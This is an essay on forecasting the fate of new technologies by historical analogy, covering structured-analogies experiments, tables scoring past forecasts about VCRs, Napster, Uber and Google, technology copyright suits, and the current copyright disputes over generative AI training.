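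The idea that people leave a social network when their friends do was reasonable. Cannarella and Spechler pointed to reports in 2013 that Facebook was losing some of its younger users, and the Pew Research Center found that the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Many teenagers had moved to Instagram, which belongs to the same company.

The MySpace analogy relied on a single failure, while most Bass forecasts are based on products that nearly all succeeded. Bruno Ribeiro, a computer scientist, avoided both problems in a 2014 study of 22 websites, with roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. He also used daily counts of users instead of searches, and tried to identify which sites could sustain themselves.

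| Forecast | Outcome addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *DIRECTV*, made in 1992: 9.4 million satellite subscribers after five years | Technology | Right; 6% too low |
| Analysts in Time, 1994: 8 to 10 million satellite customers by 2000 | Technology | Partly right; about 12 million |
| Wolzien, 1994: satellite will take 1% of cable's growth | Incumbents | Wrong |
| McKinsey, about 1980, as others tell it: 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000 | Technology | Wrong, if McKinsey made it |
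| Cannarella and Spechler, 2014: Facebook will lose 80% of its users by 2017 | Firm | Wrong |

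## Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Some studies use one product's sales curve to forecast another product's sales. Most predictions about Napster, Google Books and Uber, however, were about decisions, such as whether a court would rule for the company or whether a city would ban it. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong ran the main experiment on predicting decisions by analogy.

People who reason from precedent may find one case that supports their view and then stop looking. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on the Welsh oil port of Milford Haven, which it considered the most similar site. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

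### Eight real conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, gave experts short descriptions of real conflicts and asked them to choose how each one ended from three to six possible outcomes. They disguised some of the conflicts and discarded answers from anyone who recognised one.

Some experts picked an outcome directly. Others used a procedure called structured analogies. They listed as many similar cases as they could, noted how each resembled and differed from the conflict, and rated its similarity from 0 to 10. They also marked which possible outcome was closest to what had happened in each case. The researchers then followed a fixed rule and used the outcome marked for the highest-rated case as the forecast.

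The 2004 working-paper version includes a form that one expert completed for a hostile bid for a phone company. The expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank's buyer had succeeded at about its first offer, so the rule forecast the same result for the phone company.

The table shows the share of forecasts that were right. It covers 106 forecasts from unaided experts and 97 from structured analogies.

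| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a phone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupy a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports players demand 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee disputes the downgrading of her job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer considers costly new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket chain considers a new way of selling appliances | 33% | 38% | 50% |
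| Two countries quarrel over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses demand more pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from the sports and dam disputes. The average gain was about 14 percentage points over all eight conflicts and about 5 points without those two. The researchers reported a probability of 0.04 that chance alone would produce such a gain. Their test did not allow for analogies making forecasts worse, and allowing for that would double the figure to about 0.08.

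Experts who thought of two or more analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of only one. Accuracy reached 60% when they also had direct experience of the closest case. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way. It may also be due more to the experts' experience than to the method, since someone who has been through several similar disputes may predict the next one well without using the method.

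The comparison between the two main groups has a similar weakness. The researchers did not assign experts at random, and they moved those who could not think of an analogy into the unaided group, which left only experts who knew a similar case in the structured group. But the experts they moved were slightly more accurate than the rest of the unaided group, so moving them did not exaggerate the benefit of analogies.

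Comparing the rule with the same experts' judgement gives better evidence for the method. After listing their analogies, the experts made their own predictions, and 42% were right. In 22 cases, the expert's prediction contradicted the expert's analogies. Only 25% of those predictions were right, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Long experience of managing conflicts did not make experts' forecasts more accurate, but first-hand knowledge of the earlier case apparently did. Forecasts were right 49% of the time when the expert or someone close to the expert had been involved in the earlier case, and 37% when the expert knew it only from other people's accounts. Writers who compared Uber with the jitney in 2014 knew the jitney only from histories. But first-hand knowledge does not guarantee an accurate forecast, since Shirky had watched Napster rise and fall and still misjudged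 how open courses would affect universities.

The researchers also tried four rules that used all of the analogies, which were right 39% or 40% of the time. Using only the most similar case worked better, the reverse of what Goodwin and colleagues found for product sales. This may be because the experts could judge which similarities mattered, while the product study gave every attribute equal weight. The gap is only about 6 points, so it could also be luck.

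Some forecasters did well without any precedent. According to Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, people who acted out the roles of the parties in eight conflicts reached the same decision as the real parties 62% of the time. Green and Armstrong asked novices to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each way. Their forecasts were no better than those of other novices.

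None of the eight conflicts was about whether a new technology would survive lawsuits, regulation or competition. The outcome of each also depended on one decision by a few known parties, whereas Uber's fate depended on hundreds of councils, legislatures and courts over a decade. The experiment is reasonable evidence that listing several cases and forecasting from them is more accurate than intuition, but it does not show that forecasts about technology would reach the same 46% or 60% accuracy.

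### Twenty-six false alarms

Green and Armstrong later applied the method to climate change. They asked experts for past cases of "widespread alarm over predictions of serious harm" that people could avert only at considerable cost. An alarm qualified if it concerned a catastrophe caused by human effects on the environment, had the support of scientists, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action.

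In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Green started with 71 proposed cases and kept 26. He and Armstrong judged that none of the alarming forecasts had been accurate, and that government action had done harm in 20 of the 23 cases where it was taken. *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) cited the same 26 cases and argued for forecasting no change in temperature. That forecast has been wrong so far, since 2015 to 2024 were the ten warmest years on record.

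In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman disputed the scores that Green and Armstrong had given two of their cases. He had studied radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, and had followed research on whether power lines cause cancer. Green and Armstrong scored the radon forecast −1, meaning that the effect was the opposite of the one forecast, which implied that radon in homes saves lives. Most experts believe that it causes thousands of cancers a year in the United States. Gelman thought that power lines had no effect on cancer, so the power line forecast should have scored 0 instead of −1. He also questioned whether risks with such clear limits were comparable to climate change.

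A reader commented on Gelman's post that none of the 26 forecasts had been coded as accurate. Warnings about leaded petrol and asbestos came with scientific support and calls for action, and they were right, so the absence of any accurate forecast suggests a fault in the selection or the coding. Even a perfect list would have been a weak guide, because whether people were right about pesticides has little bearing on how much heat carbon dioxide traps.

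Lemley's list of false alarms has a similar problem, because he grouped newspapers with music. Structured analogies do not prevent this kind of error, but they make it easier to find. Gelman could identify the mistake about radon because Green and Armstrong had published a score for each case.

### Two digital policies

The experiment closest to technology forecasting concerned two schemes run by the government of an EU country. One paid university students up to €400 towards a laptop. The other offered parents of high-school pupils free training in internet safety, a certificate and two months of broadband.

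*A strategic forecasting framework for governmental decision making* had already proposed structured analogies as a way to predict how well policies would work. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, tested a simplified version, in which the experts made the final forecasts themselves instead of leaving them to a rule. They compared this with three alternatives:

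- 20 experts used unaided judgement;
- 10 experts used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously and then revise their forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's answers;
- 5 experts recalled analogies individually, then discussed them as a group and agreed on a forecast.

The table gives each method's average error as a percentage of the actual result.

| Question | Actual result | Unaided (20 experts) | Analogies (20) | Delphi (10) | Discussion of analogies (5) |
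|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop | 87% | 12% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| Weeks until half of the students took part | 3.5 | 214% | 146% | 111% | 71% |
| Parents trained | 52% | 47% | 41% | 27% | 5% |
| Parents certified | 31% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 36% |
| Parents who took up broadband | 15% | 146% | 191% | 167% | 100% |
| Average error | | 95% | 87% | 69% | 43% |

Analogies reduced the average error by 8.4%, but they made the forecast of broadband take-up worse. Experts overestimated take-up with every method, perhaps because the schemes they remembered had been popular or because many parents already had broadband.

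The small overall improvement came entirely from the less expert half of the forecasters. Their average error, recalculated from the published errors, was about 125% without analogies and 86% with them. The same calculation for the more expert half gives about 59% without analogies and 89% with them. These averages depend heavily on two questions with small correct answers, where a modest miss produces a large percentage error.

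The experts recalled only about one analogy each per scheme, so few of them met the condition under which Green and Armstrong's method had worked best. The discussion group pooled three analogies for the laptops and four for the parents' training. Its members were all highly expert, and their average error was about 64% even before they talked, so part of the group's success came from the choice of members. *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (2011), a University of Manchester thesis, also found that analogies improved on unaided judgement, but in its tests the number of analogies an expert recalled did not seem to matter.

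### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school curriculum and expected to finish its proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a colleague to think of similar teams, which formed a comparison class, also called a reference class. The colleague replied that about 40% of them had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

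The Good Judgment Project, a university team, tested whether training improves forecasts. It competed in four yearly tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, in which its volunteers answered questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. The project randomly assigned forecasters to either no training or a course of under an hour, which taught them to use comparison classes and base rates, average independent estimates, update on new evidence and watch for common biases.

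Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Green and Armstrong's that teaching people a method improves their forecasts, but the evidence is for the course as a whole. A different course in the first year taught people to imagine best and worst cases and challenge their assumptions, and it improved scores by 11%.

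In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Using comparison classes was associated with better scores, while using the advice about political leaders and institutions was not. Careful forecasters may have been more likely to look for a comparison class, so the association does not prove that using one improved the forecast. The questions also had deadlines of months, while legislation on digital audio tape and Uber's growth took ten years or more to play out.

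### Scoring old technology forecasts

In a 2013 study, Shannon Fye and three colleagues compared old predictions about technology by the methods used to make them. They reported that quantitative forecasts, such as those that extend a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and that forecasts further into the future were less accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This fits David Bowie's 2002 forecast that music would become like running water, which correctly anticipated streaming but expected it too early.

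In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called very likely. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel of experts had judged fewer than half of these forecasts both correct and on time. For computing and communications, the share was about 80%. Albright attributed the difference to decades of steadily falling costs and rising capabilities in those fields, which gave the forecasters a trend to follow.

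In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists and found that most were wrong far more often than right. People who knew an industry in detail, such as Microsoft's leaders writing in internal documents in the 1990s, did much better.

These studies suggest when a forecaster needs an analogy, although they did not test analogies themselves. A digital technology's own trend is probably a better guide to its future capabilities and cost than any earlier product. Precedent is more useful for predicting how a court will rule on a new kind of copying, which nobody can do by extending a trend.

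### When the pattern has already broken

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they also rely on precedent. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers tested dozens of ways to word forecasting questions for language models. Most made almost no difference, but asking the models to consider base rates helped slightly.

*History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes the opposite danger. It reviews the failures of forecasting agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One question asked whether the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The EU had amended them in February, April, July and September, and in each of two runs the agent put the chance of another amendment at 95%. The EU did not amend them again until March 2026,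 so each forecast had a Brier score of about 0.90, close to the worst possible.

The earlier amendments had been leading up to a legal deadline in mid-October, which the September package had dealt with. The agent had noted both the deadline and the possibility that the package had reduced the need for further action, but it still dismissed a pause as contradicting "established patterns". Eric Schmidt made a similar mistake when he argued that Google could fall as Yahoo had, because he relied on a run of cases after the conditions behind them had changed.

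In another example, the agent gave a 25% chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw at least 1.3 million ballots, which no general election for mayor had done since 2001. But the earlier elections had been uncompetitive, and in 2025 an independent candidate was courting voters whom the closed primary had shut out. New Yorkers cast 2.2 million ballots. FutureSearch chose these examples from failures, so they do not show how often the error occurs, although the company reports seeing it more often than the opposite error. Anthropic has since released newer models.

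## What the cases have in common and where they differ

FutureSearch could identify its agents' worst forecasts because it had kept them all. Nobody kept a full record of predictions about the VCR, Napster or Uber, so the table below includes only forecasts that survived in print. Each row lists the earlier case the forecaster relied on, if any, and a verdict on each outcome the forecast addressed. "Partly" means partly right, and "open" means not yet decided. Where a forecaster made several claims about one outcome, the cell has a verdict on each.

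| Forecaster | Source case | Target | Firm | Technology | Law | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimmer, 1972 | None | Photocopier | | | | Wrong |
| McKinsey, about 1980 | None known | Mobile phone | | Wrong | | |
| Valenti, 1982 | None | VCR | | | | Wrong |
| Ferris, 1982 | None | VCR | | | | Right |
| Kummel, 1982 | None | VCR | | | | Right |
| Japanese estimate, 1982 | None | VCR | | Partly | | |
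| Goodale, 1982 | Cable television | VCR | | | Wrong | |
| Legislators and lobbyists, 1982 | None | VCR | | | Wrong | |
| Warner, 1982 | None | Audio taping | | | | Wrong |
| Bass and colleagues, 1992 | Cable television | Satellite television | | Right | | |
| Analysts in Time, 1994 | None | Satellite television | | Partly | | |
| Wolzien, 1994 | None | Satellite television | | | | Wrong |
| Barlow, 2000 | Grateful Dead | File sharing | | | Wrong | |
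| Bowie, 2002 | Water and electricity | Online music | | Partly | | |
| Bowie, 2002 | None | Online music | | | Wrong | Partly |
| Band, 2005 | *Kelly* ruling | Google Books | | | Right | |
| Hanratty, 2005 | Fair use rulings | Google Books | | | Wrong | |
| Mass Law Blog, 2005 | None; rejected *Kelly* | Google Books | | | Wrong | |
| Kupferschmid, 2005 | None | Google Books | | | | Wrong |
| Sites, 2006 | *Kelly* and other rulings | Google Books | | | Right | |
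| Hughes, 2006 | Napster and Kazaa | Google Books | | | Wrong | |
| Lemley, 2010 | Earlier false alarms | Record companies | | | | Right |
| Lemley, 2010 | Earlier false alarms | Newspapers | | | | Wrong |
| Christensen and Horn, 2011–17 | Disrupted industries | Colleges | | Right | | Wrong; partly; open |
| Schmidt, 2011 | Displaced technologies | Google | | Wrong | | |
| Shirky, 2012 | Napster | Universities | | Wrong | | Wrong |
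| Pacific Standard, about 2012 | Jitney | Uber | | | Wrong | |
| Shirky, 2014 | Napster | Airbnb | | | Partly | |
| CoinDesk, 2014 | Napster | Bitcoin | | Partly | | |
| Cannarella and Spechler, 2014 | MySpace | Facebook | Wrong | | | |
| Damodaran, 2014 (size) | Taxi trade | Uber | Wrong | | | |
| Damodaran, 2014 (local winners) | None | Uber | Partly | | | |
| Gurley, 2014 | Mobile phone | Uber | Partly | Wrong | | |
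| Econlib, 2014 | Jitney | Uber | | | Wrong | |
| Gizmodo, 2014 | Jitney | Uber | | | Right; partly | |
| Schmidt, 2014 | Yahoo and AOL | Google | Wrong | Right | | |
| The Saturday Evening Post, 2015 | Jitney | Uber | Right | | | |
| TechSpective, 2015 | Napster | Uber | Wrong | Right | | Right |
| Kalanick, 2016 | The horse | Private car | | Wrong | | |
| Argument in Human Transit, 2018 | Unregulated taxis | Uber | Wrong | | | |
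| Justice Department, 2020 | Microsoft ruling | Google | | | Right; under appeal | |
| Walker, 2020 | None | Google | | | Wrong; under appeal | |

That makes 52 verdicts, 16 of them on forecasts that cited no earlier case. The count below covers the other 36, with the figure for all 52 in brackets.

| Outcome | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Not yet decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 (1) | 1 (2) | 5 (5) | 0 (0) |
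| Technology | 4 (4) | 2 (4) | 4 (5) | 0 (0) |
| Law | 4 (4) | 2 (2) | 6 (10) | 0 (0) |
| Incumbents | 2 (4) | 1 (2) | 3 (8) | 1 (1) |

Historical analogies were most accurate in predicting whether people would adopt a technology and least accurate in predicting what would happen to a firm. The difference is only a few forecasts, and a third of the 36 verdicts concern Uber, so these counts are not reliable success rates.

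All five wrong forecasts about firms were too gloomy. This may be due more to which firms people still discuss than to the precedents. Pacific Standard applied the lesson of the jitneys to Uber, Lyft and Sidecar. Sidecar closed at the end of 2015, so a forecast that it would vanish as the jitneys did would have been right, but few people remember the company or any forecasts about it.

Three of the four legal forecasts that relied on court rulings were right, compared with one of the eight that relied on the history of an industry or a product. A judge has to follow an earlier ruling or explain why it does not apply, but city councils in 2014 did not have to follow what Los Angeles had done about jitneys. Three of the four forecasts based on rulings concerned the same lawsuit, though, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

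### The alarms that people remember

Valenti's remark about the Boston strangler has lasted because it is vivid and the industry he spoke for then made a fortune. Alarms that come true soon look like common sense, so people don't quote them. Failed reassurances are forgotten too. When *Popular Mechanics* asked film executives about television in 1928, Carl Laemmle, the founder of Universal, said that in 22 years he had "never seen the time when science and invention damaged the industry". On that precedent, he predicted that television would be a blessing. Copyhype quotes him as evidence that studios welcomed new technology. His forecast was half right at best. American cinema attendance roughly halved between the late 1940s and the late 1950s, although the studios later did well making television programmes.

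Even Sousa's often-quoted attack on mechanical music was less foolish than its reputation suggests. Lemley points out that Sousa worried mainly that amateurs would stop singing and playing once machines and professionals did it for them. American piano sales peaked in 1909, three years after he wrote.

Theatre musicians had a much clearer case. In October 1928 a New Zealand newspaper article, *"Talkies" Threaten Cinema Orchestras*, reported a forecast that sound films would put 50,000 American musicians out of work within two years. The musicians' union collected 2% of its employed members' income, so its accounts show how many had work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1931), the number of theatre musicians paying fell from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 13,860 in 1929–30 and 9,795 in 1930–31, a loss of half the jobs in two years.

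The figure of 50,000 was impossible, since only about 22,000 musicians worked in cinema pits in 1926, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in the union magazine Allegro. But the reassurances were worse predictions. *The Birth of the Talkies* recounts that the union's president, Joseph Weber, expected the film business to "adjust itself back to the human element" in about a year. In April 1929 the *New York Times* declared the crisis over because film studios were hiring orchestras. By late 1929, according to TIME's *Music*, Weber estimated that 10,000 musicians were jobless and was ready to spend up to $500,000 on advertisements against mechanical music.

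The Depression began partway through these job losses, but it can't explain most of them. Allegro reports that cinema attendance rose from 50 million a week in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that no musicians had lost their jobs to sound in theatres that also staged live acts. The losses came in ordinary picture houses, which had each employed one to seven musicians.

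Some workers gained from sound film. A sound projector needed two licensed operators, where a silent one had needed a man and a boy, and membership of the projectionists' and stagehands' union rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931. Theatre chains said they had hired more projectionists than they had dismissed musicians, though nobody had figures to check this, and the new jobs did not go to the musicians. "Incumbents" is therefore too broad a category for sound film, because it covers both the film companies, which prospered from the change, and the pit musicians, half of whom lost their living.

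Bill Gates correctly predicted both the direction and the pace of the decline in newspaper classified advertising. In *The Road Ahead* (1995), excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he wrote that "classified revenues will be threatened" once most customers shopped electronically, but that newspapers would not disappear overnight. American newspapers' classified revenue fell from its peak of $19.6 billion in 2000 to $4.6 billion in 2012, according to MinnPost's *How Craigslist killed newspapers' golden goose* (2014). Job advertisements fell fastest, and Poynter (2010) found that they brought in a tenth as much in 2009 as in 2000.

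Craigslist, the mostly free listings site, usually gets the blame for newspapers' lost classified revenue. The economists Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that it saved advertisers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, according to NYU Stern. But classified revenue in 2009 alone was more than $13 billion below its peak, so the recession and other sites must also have caused much of the loss. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, by Djourelova, Durante and Martin, found that papers cut newsroom staff after Craigslist arrived, especially editors who covered politics, and then lost readers.

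In the early 1990s, a columnist in the American Journalism Review feared that phone companies would use electronic Yellow Pages to take classified advertising. He was right that the revenue was at risk, but other companies took it.

These alarms were included because they came true, so they can't show how often alarms come true. Estimating that rate requires a sample chosen without regard to how each case ended.

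### Fifteen products that content companies sued

In October 2013, Techdirt's *15 Technologies The Legacy Content Companies Have Sued In The Past* reprinted a list from Project DISCO's *15 Technologies That Content Industries Sued After Diamond Rio*. The list names products that had faced copyright suits since the record industry's 1998 case against the Rio MP3 player. A technology trade association runs Project DISCO, and the list supported its view that such suits hold back innovation. The selection is still useful because many of the disputes were unresolved in 2013, and the writer could not have known how they would end.

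| Product and year of first suit | What it did | Final ruling | Disputed product | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3.com, 2000 | Played customers' own CDs online | Lost | Closed | Sold to Universal Music's owner |
| iCraveTV, 2000 | Streamed broadcast television from Canada | Lost | Closed | Closed |
| ReplayTV, 2001 | Skipped commercials, shared recordings | None | Features dropped | Bankrupt |
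| ClearPlay, 2002 | Skipped sex and violence on DVDs | None; Congress legalised it | Survived | Survived |
| Search engines (Google), 2004 | Copied and indexed web pages and images | Won | Survived | Survived |
| Cablevision, 2006 | Recorded programmes on remote machines | Won on appeal | Survived | Survived |
| Veoh, 2006 | Hosted users' videos | Won | Survived until 2024 | Bankrupt |
| YouTube, 2007 | Hosted users' videos | Won, then settled | Survived | Survived |
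| MP3tunes, 2007 | Stored users' music online | Mostly lost | Closed | Bankrupt |
| Vimeo, 2009 | Hosted users' videos | Won | Survived | Survived |
| Zediva, 2011 | Streamed rented DVDs | Lost | Closed | Closed |
| ReDigi, 2012 | Resold used music downloads | Lost | Closed | Bankrupt |
| Dish Hopper, 2012 | Skipped commercials | Mostly won | Survived, with limits | Survived |
| Aereo, 2012 | Streamed broadcasts from tiny antennas | Lost | Closed | Bankrupt |
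| TVEyes, 2013 | Let clients search and watch broadcasts | Lost | Survived without Fox | Survived |

Thirteen of the disputes produced a ruling, and the challenger won six of them (46%), close to the 50% that Sites found in his larger collection of fair use cases. Eight of the 15 products survived, as did seven of the 15 companies (47%). With so few cases, the true company survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to about three-quarters.

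The technologies did far better than the companies. In 14 of the 15 cases, people can now lawfully do more or less what the product allowed, though often through another supplier and at a higher price. Aereo charged a small monthly fee for broadcast channels that viewers can now watch online in much more expensive licensed packages. The exception is ReDigi's market in second-hand downloads, which has no lawful mass-market successor.

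The list omits Napster, as one Techdirt commenter complained, along with Grokster, LimeWire and Google Books. Adding those four would lower the challengers' record to seven wins in 17 rulings, and the share of companies that survived to eight in 19. The list also covers only products that drew lawsuits, so it can't supply a base rate for new technologies in general, many of which incumbents license or ignore.

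A court victory usually kept a company alive. Five of the six winners survived, compared with one of the seven losers. The exception among the winners, Veoh, went bankrupt in February 2010, five months after a federal judge ruled for it without a trial and nearly two years before an appeals court upheld that ruling. Vimeo had the money to wait. Record companies sued it in 2009, and an appeals court did not confirm that the safe harbour protected it until January 2025, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Capitol Records v. Vimeo*. The National Law Review's *DMCA Safe Harbor* (2025) reports that when the record companies asked the court to reconsider, it removed a footnote that September but did not change the result.

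Of the companies that lost in court, TVEyes was the one that survived, and it kept every channel but Fox's. The appeals court gave more weight to the harm to Fox's market than to the service's new purpose, and Proskauer's *Fair Use in Flux* (2019) reports that TVEyes then agreed to stop supplying Fox's programmes.

The companies' results match what they did with other people's work more closely than how inventive they were. Six companies (MP3.com, iCraveTV, Zediva, ReDigi, Aereo and TVEyes) themselves supplied copyrighted recordings or programmes without a licence for that service, and all six lost. Of the four that stored what users uploaded, three won. Cablevision and Dish, which already paid for the programmes their customers recorded, both won. A pattern is easy to find in 15 cases once the results are known, so this one needs testing on later disputes.

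### Four rules for choosing a source case

The first rule is to choose an earlier case because it shares a cause with the new one, even if the products look nothing alike. For example, four publications used the history of the jitney, Uber's supposed ancestor, and reached opposite forecasts. Pacific Standard and Econlib wrongly predicted that Uber would lose as the jitneys had. Gizmodo and The Saturday Evening Post asked why the jitneys had lost, saw that the same causes did not apply to Uber, and made the correct forecast.

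Grokster is an exception to this rule. Like Sony, it had no control over its product once a customer had it, but it still lost because of its own conduct.

The second rule, based on control of distribution, is to identify who can withhold something the new product needs and look for an earlier case in which a similar party could do the same. Record companies could withhold music from digital audio tape and later make Spotify wait for its licences. Universities could withhold the degree from Udacity. Napster was a poor guide to Bitcoin because nobody could withhold anything essential from Bitcoin.

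In 2006, Netscape looked like an excellent precedent for Google by this test, because Microsoft still controlled the browser most people used. Microsoft then lost that control to Google, so the company that has control at the start may not keep it.

Third, the cases differ in whether the people who liked a product could put pressure on whoever would decide its fate. VCR owners were voters, and Congress never made them pay a levy. Uber's riders could lobby from their phones. ClearPlay was a small company, but its customers were parents who wanted to skip sex and violence, and Congress changed the law for them in 2005. Theatre musicians struck, sued and picketed for years, but the public went on buying tickets.

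Napster is the exception here. According to StreamCast's emails, Napster had 32 million users, about ten times the number of American VCR owners when members of Congress rushed to protect home taping in 1981. Federal judges, who are not elected, still closed the service. Users' political voice is therefore a better guide to what legislatures and city councils will do than to how courts will rule.

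Money is the last of the four, and the forecaster should compare how long each challenger could pay its lawyers and cover its losses. Five of the products on the 2013 list belonged to large companies when the suits began: Google's search engine, YouTube, Cablevision's recorder, the Hopper and Vimeo, which the media group IAC owned. All five won and survived. Of the other ten, only ClearPlay and TVEyes survived as companies. Some of that gap may reflect caution, since a large company with good lawyers is less likely to launch something like Zediva.

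MP3.com raised more than $370 million when it went public in 1999, but within two years a single court ruling had closed its CD service and pushed it into a sale. Investors' money gives a company time, which helps when a dispute moves slowly or the company can win over a legislature. The money helped MP3.com very little against a judge who could award damages for every CD it had copied.

Few earlier cases will match a new one on all four counts, but a forecaster can use several that each match on some. This fits Green and Armstrong's finding that experts who recalled two or more analogies forecast better than those who recalled one. None of the rules helps predict how large a market will grow or how fast. Gurley's comparison with mobile phones and Damodaran's with the taxi trade both led to poor estimates of Uber's size, and for such forecasts the average of several earlier products is safer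 than any single one.

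## Generative AI and copyright law

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, pictures or music after training on enormous collections of existing work. The developer copies the works, breaks them into small pieces and adjusts the system's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. Most developers did not ask the copyright owners for permission, and many owners have sued. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new suits that month.

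AI companies argue that training is fair use because Google's scanning of library books was. Commentators who expect the companies to end up buying licences cite Napster as a precedent. Others cite the player piano and the VCR as evidence that creators will prosper even if machines flood the market with new work.

### The Google Books precedent

According to *Generative AI's Napster Moment* (Lyons, 2024), OpenAI relies partly on the Google Books ruling. Both companies copied vast numbers of whole works without permission, and neither did so to let people read the copies. Sag develops the argument in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (October 2026). He formally supports neither side, but he considers training highly transformative because the system learns statistical patterns from the works, and any one work usually has a tiny influence on the result.

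The comparison is weakest on what users receive. Google showed only snippets, whereas a chatbot can write a news summary or a novel that someone reads instead of existing work.

The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, likewise argued in its brief that Google Books and the image-search rulings do not fit AI. Its chief executive is Keith Kupferschmid, who in 2005 saw no legal basis for Google's scanning. The group also argued that a 2023 Supreme Court decision had undermined the older fair use rulings. In that case, the Andy Warhol Foundation licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. The justices held that this use served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from, which counted against fair use.

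Google Books matters most in the suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, because Judge Sidney Stein is hearing them in Manhattan and is bound by the rulings of the Second Circuit, which decided that case. He is also bound by the court's 1994 ruling against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. Texaco lost partly because publishers already sold licences for such copying.

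The Copyright Alliance says a market for AI training licences exists too, citing OpenAI's 2023 deal with the Associated Press and Amazon's 2025 deal with the *New York Times*. Sag replies that such deals show a market for access to valuable material, not for permission to use the whole internet. Finding and paying each owner would usually cost more than the permission was worth. Both could be right, since a court could find a working market for newspaper archives and none for old forum posts.

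### Two Californian rulings and market dilution

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its model Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping millions of pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called the ruling nuanced. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the thirteen authors suing it had offered almost no evidence that its training harmed their sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision rested on its own evidence, so neither settles later cases.

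Chhabria also explained how future authors might win. Copyright owners usually prove market harm by showing that people can get their work from the copier instead of buying it. He thought AI could harm authors even without reproducing their text, because a system trained on romance or spy novels lets anyone produce large numbers of competing ones. Lawyers call this market dilution. He concluded that it would make training without permission illegal in many circumstances. He expected the effect to vary, and thought famous authors might lose less than typical genre novelists.

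Alsup had rejected the dilution theory with an analogy, saying the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Chhabria thought the comparison inapt, because a pupil cannot produce countless books in almost no time. Both judges accepted that people and machines learn from books, but they disagreed about whether the speed and volume of the output matter legally. The US Copyright Office has called the theory uncharted territory.

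### Whether a flood of new work ruins creators

In *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and ‘Market Floods’*, Slater and Sinnreich (2025) replied to Chhabria with five centuries of precedents. Slater had worked on public policy at Google for 15 years. In the 15th century, the Venetian friar Filippo de Strata complained that printers flooded the market with cheap, indecent books and drove out good writers. Printing instead enlarged the market for new and old authors alike. Hardcover publishers feared paperbacks, then earned money by selling paperback rights. The musicians' union feared synthesizers and drum machines, but many musicians took them up. Slater and Sinnreich also cite Will Page, a former Spotify economist, who estimates that more music comes out in a day now than in all of 1989, yet investors are paying more for old song catalogues.

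They conclude that a flood of new works can create new markets, lower the cost of making work and raise the value of whatever stays scarce, such as concerts. They argue that courts should not presume harm from AI, but they do not claim that it must bring these benefits.

Their examples are less reassuring than they look, because the paperback and the videotape were new ways to sell an existing work, and its owner took a share. A novel that a chatbot writes is not an edition of anyone's book. Bobby Rosenbloum, a lawyer for digital music services, made this distinction in a panel discussion published as *What's Past Is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025), saying that most earlier technologies had threatened the way people received content, whereas AI threatens the content itself.

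The better precedents are therefore machines that did the creator's job. Synthesizers are one, and sound film, which Slater and Sinnreich leave out, is another. Film companies prospered from sound while theatre musicians lost their jobs. An industry can grow while the kind of author Chhabria had in mind suffers heavy losses. The prices of famous song catalogues are also little evidence of how that author will fare.

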